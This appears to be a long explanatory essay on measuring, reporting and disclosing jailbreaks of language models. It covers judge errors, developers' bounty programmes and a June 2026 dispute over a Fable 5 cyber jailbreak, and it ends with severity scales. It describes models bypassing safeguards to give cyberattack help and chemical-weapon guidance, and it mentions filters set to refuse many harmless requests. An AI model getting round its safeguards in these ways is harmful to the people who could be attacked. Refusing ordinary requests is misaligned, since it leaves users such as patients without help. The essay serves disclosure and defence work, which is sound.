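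Repetition matters for single requests too. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that nearly one prompt in five got both the lowest and the highest possible score within ten tries. Samples also need to be larger than people tend to expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 25%, she would need about 250 different requests for each version. Sending ten requests 25 times each wouldn't be equivalent, because replies to the same request resemble each other.

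Unequal numbers of attempts can produce a difference in success rates larger than most real ones. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 attempts at each request and another scored 31% with one. They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to an old Llama model on a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Earlier researchers had reported 31% for the same model and requests with one attempt each, although they used a different judge.

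The judge introduces errors of its own, and they don't necessarily cancel out when she uses the same judge throughout. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose $\alpha$ is 15% for both versions and the judge catches 90% of real failures. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies from the old version, she measures about 15%. If the new version writes in a style that confuses the judge, and it flags 13%, she measures about 25%. The safeguards haven't changed at all.

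Judges do make errors of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models. *MultiBreak* (2026), which compared automated judges with people, reports that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Salmani and Lewis used a later version of Llama Guard, so their exact percentages should be treated with some caution. REPRO had a different problem, because the same judge both steered the search and scored it. People aren't a perfect standard either. When two research assistants graded Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, their scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41.

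Finally, a reply can look like a failure without being one. *JailMeter* describes models that agree to a harmful request and then produce nothing that fulfils it. Conversely, Franco found that about a fifth of a sample of confirmed failures opened with what looked like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful material, so whoever judges the replies has to read them to the end. Answering a request is also not a failure if the request was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" requests about politics from one test set against OpenAI's usage policy and found that only one would clearly have violated it.

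### What goes in the report

The report needs an entry for each of these errors. The table uses an invented case in which the researcher sends the same 200 requests to two versions and finds 30 failures in the old one and 50 in the new.

| Contents | What she might write |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | The exact model name for both versions, whether she used the API or the chat product, the dates of every test, and the results of the repeated check set |
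| Protocol | One attempt per request, with the same attack, settings and attacker model for both versions, and which of the three kinds of erosion she is claiming |
| Counts with intervals | 30 of 200 and 50 of 200. Of the requests, 34 got worse and 14 got better. The net rise is 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 |
| Judge validation | Two people read 100 full replies from each version, including some that the judge had passed, with the judge's error rates given separately for each version |
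| Harm domain | Failures by subject, with an expert's view of whether the most serious replies would have helped anyone |
| Reproduction | The requests, full transcripts, times and settings, sent to the developer privately |

A report on long conversations also needs the failure rate at each reply, the number of conversations still running then, and the results from fresh conversations. She should include the conversations in which the model recovered. If her attacker refused to attack or went off topic, she should count those rounds separately, because otherwise they make the model look more resistant than it was.

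Only the entry on reproduction contains material that would be dangerous to publish. Salmani and Lewis published their method and overall results, but withheld the harmful requests, the unsafe replies and the full conversations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) goes further and gives authorised reviewers and researchers controlled access to the details. Its public figures show unsafe responses rising from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. (That difference measures what the attacks added. It isn't evidence that any system became weaker over time.)

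She doesn't need all of this before warning a developer about a single dangerous reply. One transcript, with the version and the time, is enough for someone there to investigate. She needs the longer list to claim that safeguards have weakened, because people may act on that claim even when it's wrong. A company that read only Franco's overall rates might go back to Fable 5, which failed more often on child-safety requests under one of the two attacks. A developer that believed a false report about long conversations might make its model refuse sooner and more often. The model would then turn away some patients with ordinary medical questions and some children who needed more than a generic refusal.

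## What developers accept, and where reports go

Even a careful report is useless if nobody reads it, and it isn't obvious where the researcher should send hers. Software companies usually publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which lists the problems they want to hear about (those "in scope") and the ones they don't. Some also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. If a developer has put jailbreaks out of scope, the researcher could reasonably assume that it doesn't want her report.

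### The policies of 264 companies

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, from developers of large models to makers of data science platforms. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), not even a security email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. Among companies that build the models, about half mentioned AI risks and only 8% had no channel.

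Piao and colleagues also counted how often these policies put each kind of AI problem in or out of scope. Their percentages are sometimes inconsistent, so the table gives some of the counts.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
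| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 11 of the 264 companies mentioned jailbreaks, but the other 253 may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

The categories also overlap. "Jailbreak" describes what the attacker did and "harmful output" describes what the model produced, so the researcher could file the same finding under either name. Companies accepted harmful output more often than jailbreaks, so her choice of term might decide whether a report is eligible. Piao and colleagues also noticed that companies nearly always accepted problems they defined by a security goal, such as keeping each customer's data separate, and were more willing to exclude those they defined by a buzzword or a later harm.

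The counts fit the traditional definition of a vulnerability at least as well as they fit corporate self-interest. Self-interest could explain the contrast between extraction and jailbreaks, because copying a model harms the company that built it, while jailbreaking it mostly harms other people. Piao and colleagues do think that companies accept extraction reports because their intellectual property is at risk. But a stolen model is also a loss of confidentiality in the traditional sense, and companies were just as willing to accept reports about access to data, where the victims may be their customers.

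### The reasons for exclusion

Some companies explained why they excluded AI problems, including jailbreaks. Eight wanted more evidence of impact. Asana, for example, excluded bugs with no measurable effect on security. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five, including Meta, cited poor reproducibility. Four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the problem directly. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible.

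"Expected behaviour" is a poor reason for excluding jailbreaks. A developer that trains a model to refuse a request doesn't intend the model to comply, even if its engineers know it sometimes will. Banks also expect some fraud but still want customers to report it.

Lack of impact is a better reason to exclude a jailbreak, at least one that produces insults or information anyone could look up. Google's remark about the user's own session would exclude dangerous jailbreaks as well. When a user persuades a model to help with a weapon, no other customer's session is affected, but people elsewhere could be harmed. The definitions disagreed on whether that harm makes a jailbreak a security matter.

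Poor reproducibility makes reports hard for developers to assess. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when an input fails for staff, they can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the input works only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, an engineer has about a 40% chance of seeing it succeed in 50 attempts, and would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance. An input that works 15% of the time needs only 19 attempts for the same chance. If the researcher states the success rate, the engineer can work out how many attempts to make.

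A company that wants reports of unreliable behaviour can also set a minimum rate at which the behaviour must occur. OpenAI (2026) did this in March, when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. The programme accepts reports of text that hijacks another person's AI agent if the attack works at least half the time.

A July 2024 copy of OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme page said that model safety issues did not fit a bug bounty because they were not discrete bugs that could be directly fixed, and often needed substantial research. OpenAI still wanted the reports, and asked people to submit them through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model. It has since begun paying for some jailbreaks, although nobody has found a general fix for them.

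### OpenAI's two programmes

Piao and colleagues' data on company policies ends in August 2025, and companies have been changing these policies quickly. About 70% of the AI mentions the researchers traced dated from 2023 and 2024. Several important programmes are newer than the data.

The public bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 excludes jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception, case by case, for a flaw that gives a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation condition is close to Transluce's requirement of a specific fix, and is similarly hard to meet for a universal jailbreak that the developer can't fully repair.

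Reports of universal jailbreaks in biology go to a private programme at OpenAI. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), announced in April, offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the April terms, the NDA covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

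This is a strict test. A jailbreak that barely met the 75% threshold in FAR.AI's leaderboard study would answer all five questions in one pass about 24% of the time, assuming the questions were independent and equally hard. It might also set off moderation. OpenAI can reasonably reserve its top reward for jailbreaks that reliable, but one that fails the test may still be dangerous. OpenAI offers smaller awards for partial successes, at its discretion.

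### Anthropic's several routes

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is similar. It pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers (models that screen requests and replies) and draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic chooses the participants, gives them free access to a test version of its latest model, and grades their submissions against an internal rubric. Participants must sign an NDA. They may say they take part, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

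One of Anthropic's stated aims for the programme is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through one central channel. The company evidently doesn't assume that its staff will have found them all. But the reward is for *novel* jailbreaks, so someone who reports that an old technique works on a new model may earn nothing.

The programme suits people who would rather be paid than publish. Its NDA makes it a strange place for the researcher to send her results, because she is already free to publish her paper, and joining could let the developer control when, or whether, it appears.

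Anthropic also takes unpaid reports without an application. Its public bug bounty covers infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, but in the policy of May 2026 Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a dedicated address with enough detail to replicate the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, also excludes jailbreaks and similarly invites reports of them, but gives a different address. In it, Anthropic also asks finders to report a flaw separately to every company it affects, and promises never to restrict them from reporting to other companies.

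It is unclear what else Anthropic promises someone who emails a jailbreak, or asks of them, because both policies exclude jailbreaks. Under those policies, Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow its rules. It says that it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also asks them to tell nobody else until they have its written confirmation or notice, but sets no deadline for giving it.

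The terms are clearer for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic opened a programme for them on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports, after the US government reportedly caused access to the model to be suspended. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

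### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's programme has changed since Piao and colleagues listed Google among the companies that most actively encouraged AI reports. Google now has a dedicated AI bounty, with one reward table for security and abuse issues. Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, SecurityWeek reports. Google still encourages people to report them, but through its products' reporting tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

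Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country. A user who gives a thumbs-down gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report, and Google states on the legal form that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to describe how a jailbreak works.

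If jailbreaks need long-term work, as Google argues, a thumbs-down makes some sense, because engineers who are gradually retraining a model may get more from thousands of examples than from one detailed report. But a thumbs-down is a poor way to report a universal jailbreak, because it shows one bad reply and not that the same method works on many other requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. If they are right, someone at Google needs to know which examples belong together, and a description of the method would show that.

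Both could be partly right, because engineers may be able to block one family of jailbreaks in a week and still need years to make a model hard to jailbreak in general. A bounty won't solve the general problem, for the reasons Google gives, but those reasons don't justify leaving a researcher who has a serious finding with no way to reach the engineers who could write a filter for it.

Meta also excludes jailbreaks and model content from its disclosure programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In a contact file for security researchers, xAI (now SpaceXAI) directs product security reports to its HackerOne bounty and jailbreak reports to its AI safety team's email address.

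Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several very harmful replies, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it takes every report seriously.

This is one person's account of one report, and an automated reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report. xAI's staff may have investigated and changed a filter without writing back. But Barton-Cooper couldn't tell whether they had done so or ignored him, and even a two-line answer would have helped him judge whether the danger had passed and whether publishing any details would be safe.

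The routes differ most in who may use them and what a researcher gives up by doing so.

| Route | Who can use it | Jailbreaks it takes | Terms on publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Anyone | Normally none | Not relevant to most jailbreaks | Case by case |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Applicants it accepts | Universal, in biology | NDA | $50,000, or less for partial success |
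| Anthropic, biology bounty | Applicants it accepts | Universal, in biology | NDA, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber, in Fable 5 | Allowed once the timing is coordinated | None |
| Anthropic, email | Anyone | Any | Unclear | None promised |
| Google, in-product tools | Any user | Single replies | No NDA | None |
| xAI, email | Anyone | Any | None stated in the contact file | None promised |

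### What the critics want changed

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find dangerous jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. They say that many companies offer no official route, and that where programmes exist, researchers usually have to accept broad NDAs and let the developer grade their work against a rubric they can't see.

Anthropic and xAI both publish addresses for jailbreak reports, so it is not literally true that someone outside the bounties has "nowhere" to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean that there is nowhere safe where the right person is reasonably likely to read the report. In their experience, getting attention took personal contacts, which most researchers don't have.

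Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the developers he criticises, so he knows how they treat reports and has commercial reasons not to offend them. He says that they listen but dispute severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. He may also have a reason to criticise them, because an organisation like FAR.AI might get work from the independent body that he and Barton-Cooper propose. What Gleave and Barton-Cooper say about the NDAs doesn't rest on their word alone, because the developers' own terms support it.

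Some confidentiality makes sense while a jailbreak still works, and perhaps permanently for the most dangerous replies. Anthropic's restriction on saying anything about a jailbreak that no longer works is harder to justify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the NDAs protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public.

The NDAs also work badly for jailbreaks that transfer between companies' models, because every affected company needs to hear about them. Suppose a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty finds that her jailbreak also defeats OpenAI's model. Under Anthropic's public policies she could tell OpenAI freely, but the bounty's terms bar her from disclosing the jailbreak outside the programme without consent, so it is at least unclear whether she may.

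Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record that a developer knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from AI, though OpenAI later retreated. The testimony supports the claim that companies have this motive, but it doesn't show that any company has ignored a report because of it, and an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

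They want developers to make several changes now. NDAs should keep prompts and harmful replies confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. NDAs should also let researchers report to governments and other affected developers. Developers should publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them, let researchers appeal to someone independent, and keep their programmes open all year for a wide range of harms.

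None of these changes would require a general solution to jailbreaks, and Anthropic's cyber programme already includes some of them. The main drawbacks would be the staff time and embarrassment involved. More open programmes would also attract more weak reports, which someone would have to read.

### Public programmes and their limits

That cost worried two British agencies that otherwise like the idea. In a joint blog post, Kate S of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute (AISI) welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure. They supported inviting the public to report jailbreaks but, despite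 the headline, did not endorse publishing them without notice.

They warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that a company needs good basic security before it invites them. It should also review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launching a programme. Otherwise, it will presumably pay outsiders to report weaknesses its own staff could have found quickly. They added that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

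The NCSC and AISI also advise that a programme should have a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success, and that reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers. This advice gives a rough way to judge the existing routes. OpenAI's five questions set a clear target, while Google's thumbs-down gives the researcher nothing to track. The NCSC and AISI left several harder questions open, including how public these programmes should be, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how companies should cooperate over attacks that work on many models.

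### Routes that don't belong to a developer

A researcher can also go to a third party. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists bounties of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. This matches the difference between jailbreaks and model theft that Piao and colleagues found in companies' policies. A person with a universal biological jailbreak would earn far more from a developer than from 0DIN, provided the developer accepted her application.

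The amount developers pay for jailbreaks matters because finders could sell them to others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recall Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious finder may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market. This is a serious worry when a jailbreak would cost thousands of dollars to find, but less of one when it is a cheap recombination of published techniques, since buyers could search for one themselves.

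Researchers can also report through CERT/CC. In July 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, academics at six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC for coordination. If a jailbreak affects several companies, this could save the researcher from writing to each one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and say it depends on developers choosing to engage. CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak note, which includes a reply only from DeepSeek, shows why that matters. A coordinator can ensure that a company receives a report and that the public eventually hears about it, but can't make the company explain what it did.

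Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. Researchers who had passed an identity check could submit reports at any time of year. The clearinghouse would grade the reports against a common rubric, using outside specialists to check the dangerous replies, and then notify all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish with credit and pay her from a fund developers contributed to. It would also release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to fix them.

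A clearinghouse would deal with the conflict of interest in letting developers grade their own failures, and with the uncertainty about whether to tell a second company, but it would also create new problems. It would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which thieves would value, and notifying every developer at once would increase the chance of a leak. Developers who paid for it might gain influence over its rubric. Identity checks would keep out some malicious people but also some honest amateurs, who already have the most trouble getting a developer's attention.

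The embargo would need a fixed end as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose giving developers a reasonable time to fix the problem, which works if they can block a class of jailbreaks quickly. If Google is right about the general problem, some developers will always be able to say the work isn't finished. A fixed period like CERT/CC's 45 days would avoid that argument.

### What an exclusion changes

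When a bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, that is weak evidence about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from one programme and pays up to $35,000 for them in another. A bounty's scope mostly reflects what the company will pay for and which team should read the report. A researcher whose result is out of scope still needs to check whether the company has named another place to send it.

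A company that has named a way to report weaknesses keeps most of its claim to advance notice. Anthropic could fairly complain if someone published a dangerous jailbreak without first sending the email it asks for. Google's claim is weaker because it has offered researchers a button with no space to describe the method, instead of the separate channel that CISA and its partners recommend for software flaws. A company that offers no way to report, or leaves a serious report unanswered for months, can hardly object that a researcher didn't wait for its reply.

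But people other than the developer also have an interest in notice. Parents whose children use the chatbot, and businesses that have built products on the model, may want a failure fixed however the company has classified it. So would the people whom a chemical weapon could injure, and they had no say in xAI's reporting rules. A developer that excludes jailbreaks gives up some of its standing to complain, but that doesn't affect the standing of these other people. If the researcher has found something dangerous and the official route is a thumbs-down button, she still has a reason to look for a safety address or a coordinator such as CERT/CC before she publishes.

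## How severity changes the answer: the Claude Fable 5 case

A jailbreak that helps someone attack a hospital's computers needs attention sooner than one that produces rude poems, but people may disagree about how serious a particular jailbreak is. Anthropic and the US government disagreed over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and customers lost access to the model for about two and a half weeks.

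### Two separate findings

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It is built on Mythos 5, which comes from a line of models known for finding and exploiting software flaws, and it adds safeguards that were supposed to make it suitable for the public.

Within days, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher well known for jailbreaks, publicly claimed to have bypassed those safeguards. Resilient Cyber calls this an alleged jailbreak. Press accounts attribute the government's decision to a different finding, by researchers at Amazon.

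Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays Politico's report that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to give information related to cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold, and that Amazon raised this with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. A Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, cites one unnamed person who said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traces the affair to a phone call from Jassy.

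Amazon has not confirmed any of this. Its spokesman said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Anthropic later referred to "the Amazon report" in its announcement, so Amazon's part in the finding is fairly well established, although our knowledge of the phone call comes from press reports.

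It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Politico's source said the government had asked for feedback, and a company answering a government's question is in a different position from a researcher deciding whom to tell. It is also unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic before it told officials. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, that it had reviewed a report it *believed* was the basis for the order, so evidently nobody in government had confirmed this.

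| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Documented |
| Within days | Pliny claims a jailbreak | Public claim, unverified |
| 11 June | Amazon raises its finding with officials | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| 11–12 June | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw the model | Press reports, which conflict on the details |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | An export control directive reaches Anthropic, which disables both models | Documented by Anthropic |
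| 26 June | The government lets selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again | Letter from the Commerce Secretary |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Documented by Anthropic |

Accounts of 11 and 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to do it, and that nobody had mentioned a national security threat beforehand. Both timelines could be roughly right if officials spent a day asking and set a deadline only at the end, but the two sides would still disagree about whether officials had explained why.

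### Why everyone lost access

The directive barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it switched both off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models.

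Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who favours such controls, told Reuters that this order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. The worldwide shutdown resulted partly from the legal instrument the government chose, so its scope is a poor measure of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

The politics also make the reaction a poor measure of severity. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration for months. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defence Secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish it. Reuters reported signs that the dispute was easing by June, and nothing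 shows the dispute caused the directive. But someone who saw only the directive couldn't tell how much of the reason for it was the jailbreak.

### Narrow or dangerous

Anthropic described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". In the demonstration it had seen, Fable 5 identified a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known. The US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist. It had designed its defences so that jailbreaks would either be narrow or take extensive resources to find, and it relied on monitoring to catch the rest. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

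The government's case is harder to state because, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the concern and officials offered only verbal evidence. Officials told reporters that people could bypass the model's safeguards. Semafor reported a more alarming suspicion, that a group linked to China had already used the same method, but couldn't establish what evidence officials had for it. Anthropic disputed the suspicion, saying that it blocks access from inside China and that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks. Outsiders have little basis for judging the suspicion, but if it was correct, the government had a good reason to hurry, just as active attacks shorten the embargo for a software flaw.

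Anthropic's best evidence was that other models could do the same thing. It said on 12 June that the capability in the report was widely available, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that defenders used it every day. Resilient Cyber reports that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 all reproduced the demonstration. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* singles out Kimi because it is open, so nobody can withdraw it from attackers. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

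Both accounts rely on Anthropic's own tests, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. Still, the claim is specific and others could check it. Apparently to support Anthropic's description, Resilient Cyber also mentions that Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist, reviewed parts of the Amazon report.

If Anthropic was right about all four models, attackers gained almost nothing from the report, since they could get the same help elsewhere without a jailbreak. Anthropic still learned from it that Fable 5's safeguards had let a particular kind of request through.

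Anthropic's argument has a gap, though. If Haiku 4.5 can reproduce a demonstration, the demonstration didn't require much capability, but the same method might still have drawn more out of Fable 5. Someone testing a jailbreak may well choose known flaws because the answers are easy to check. The worry is that the method would also have worked on difficult flaws that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic thought the method was too narrow for that, but the government may have disagreed. To settle the question, somebody would have to run the jailbreak on harder targets and compare Fable 5's results with those of the weaker models.

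The accounts also differ on what Fable 5 produced. Anthropic's June statement mentions only finding vulnerabilities, whereas Resilient Cyber says the Amazon researchers allegedly got the model to write code that exploited them. The difference matters because the classification Anthropic published in July treats finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk work. Anthropic expects to allow much of that work. Exploit development is high-risk, and Fable 5 is supposed to block it. If the allegation is true, a safeguard failed to stop something it was meant to block, though the failure may still have given attackers little help.

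A comparison with GPT-5.5 also supports Anthropic's case. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, AISI found a universal jailbreak for that model in April within six hours of testing. GPT-5.5 was publicly available in June, when Anthropic used it for comparison. OpenAI may have blocked AISI's jailbreak by then, so this doesn't prove that the government treated the two companies inconsistently. Even so, it is hard to see how a narrow jailbreak alone could justify withdrawing a model.

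### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest Fable 5 may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the classifier and, according to Resilient Cyber, confirmed the figure. CyberScoop reports that the models returned under an agreement with the Commerce Department after weeks of negotiation.

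The second half of Anthropic's claim matters as much as the 99% figure. With a 1% miss rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the protection depends on how little a successful attempt gives him.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could reproduce the demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but the arrangement fits Anthropic's view that the help was never very dangerous, and makes the new classifier look partly like a way to reassure the government. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests too, and Resilient Cyber reports running into them while using Fable 5 to look for literature on jailbreaks.

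### Two scales for severity

Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, then drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which developers and governments could use in the next dispute. Its five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reported on it in *Explained* on 9 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the scoring in more detail. The FMF is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

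Both scales use the same four factors, under slightly different names.

| Factor | Anthropic's CJS scale | FMF framework, each factor scored 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 if the jailbreak takes attackers no further than existing tools. 4 if the output is at a specialist's level, or greatly speeds up specialists, with severe consequences | 0 if existing tools do as well. 3 if the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards |
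| Breadth | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | 0 if it works for one action or target. 3 if it works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Higher when an attacker needs less effort and less skill with language models | 0 if an expert has to steer it. 3 if a novice can use it to run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Full marks if it is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be | 0 if finding it takes great expense, special access or special equipment. 3 if anyone can look it up |

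Anthropic adds up the four scores to get an initial level. Assessors may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough on its own, because the jailbreak combines badly with another open finding, or because no fix is likely soon. This last reason is nearly the opposite of Transluce's condition about a feasible fix, but the two are compatible because the lack of a fix can make a jailbreak more worrying while also weakening the case for waiting.

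The FMF groups the first two factors as severity and the other two as likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. In both systems, capability gain can limit the rest of the score. If it is zero, Anthropic rates the finding CJS-0 regardless of the other factors. Under the FMF's system, developers should still address a finding with zero capability gain, but through ordinary policies and conventional security ratings.

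### Scoring an invented finding

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a model to spot a difficult class of software flaw. On the FMF's scale she might score it as follows:

1. She compares the model's output with what existing tools can do. It saves specialists a good deal of work but falls short of what the model could do with no safeguards, so she gives capability gain a 2.
2. The jailbreak works on many programs but only for this class of flaw. Breadth gets a 1.
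3. A user with modest skill can get it to work after a few corrections. Ease of use gets a 2.
4. She found it through an expensive search and has told nobody. Ease of discovery gets a 0.

The total is 5 out of 12. In a variant that changes one fact, somebody published the technique last year, and she found only that it works on this model.

| Factor | Technique unpublished | Technique already public | Technique public, but free tools find the same flaws |
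|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | Doesn't matter |
| Ease of use | 2 | 2 | Doesn't matter |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | Doesn't matter |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The score rises from 5 to 8, entirely because of the likelihood half. Whether the rating changes depends on where the boundaries between ratings lie. The scores of 1 and 2 are also judgements, and another assessor could easily differ by a point. The score on Anthropic's scale also rises, since discoverability goes from zero to full marks and the other three factors don't change.

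A jailbreak rates as more serious on both scales if it has already been published, because attackers can already use it. This weakens prior publication as a researcher's reason for not telling the developer, although neither scale measures her obligations.

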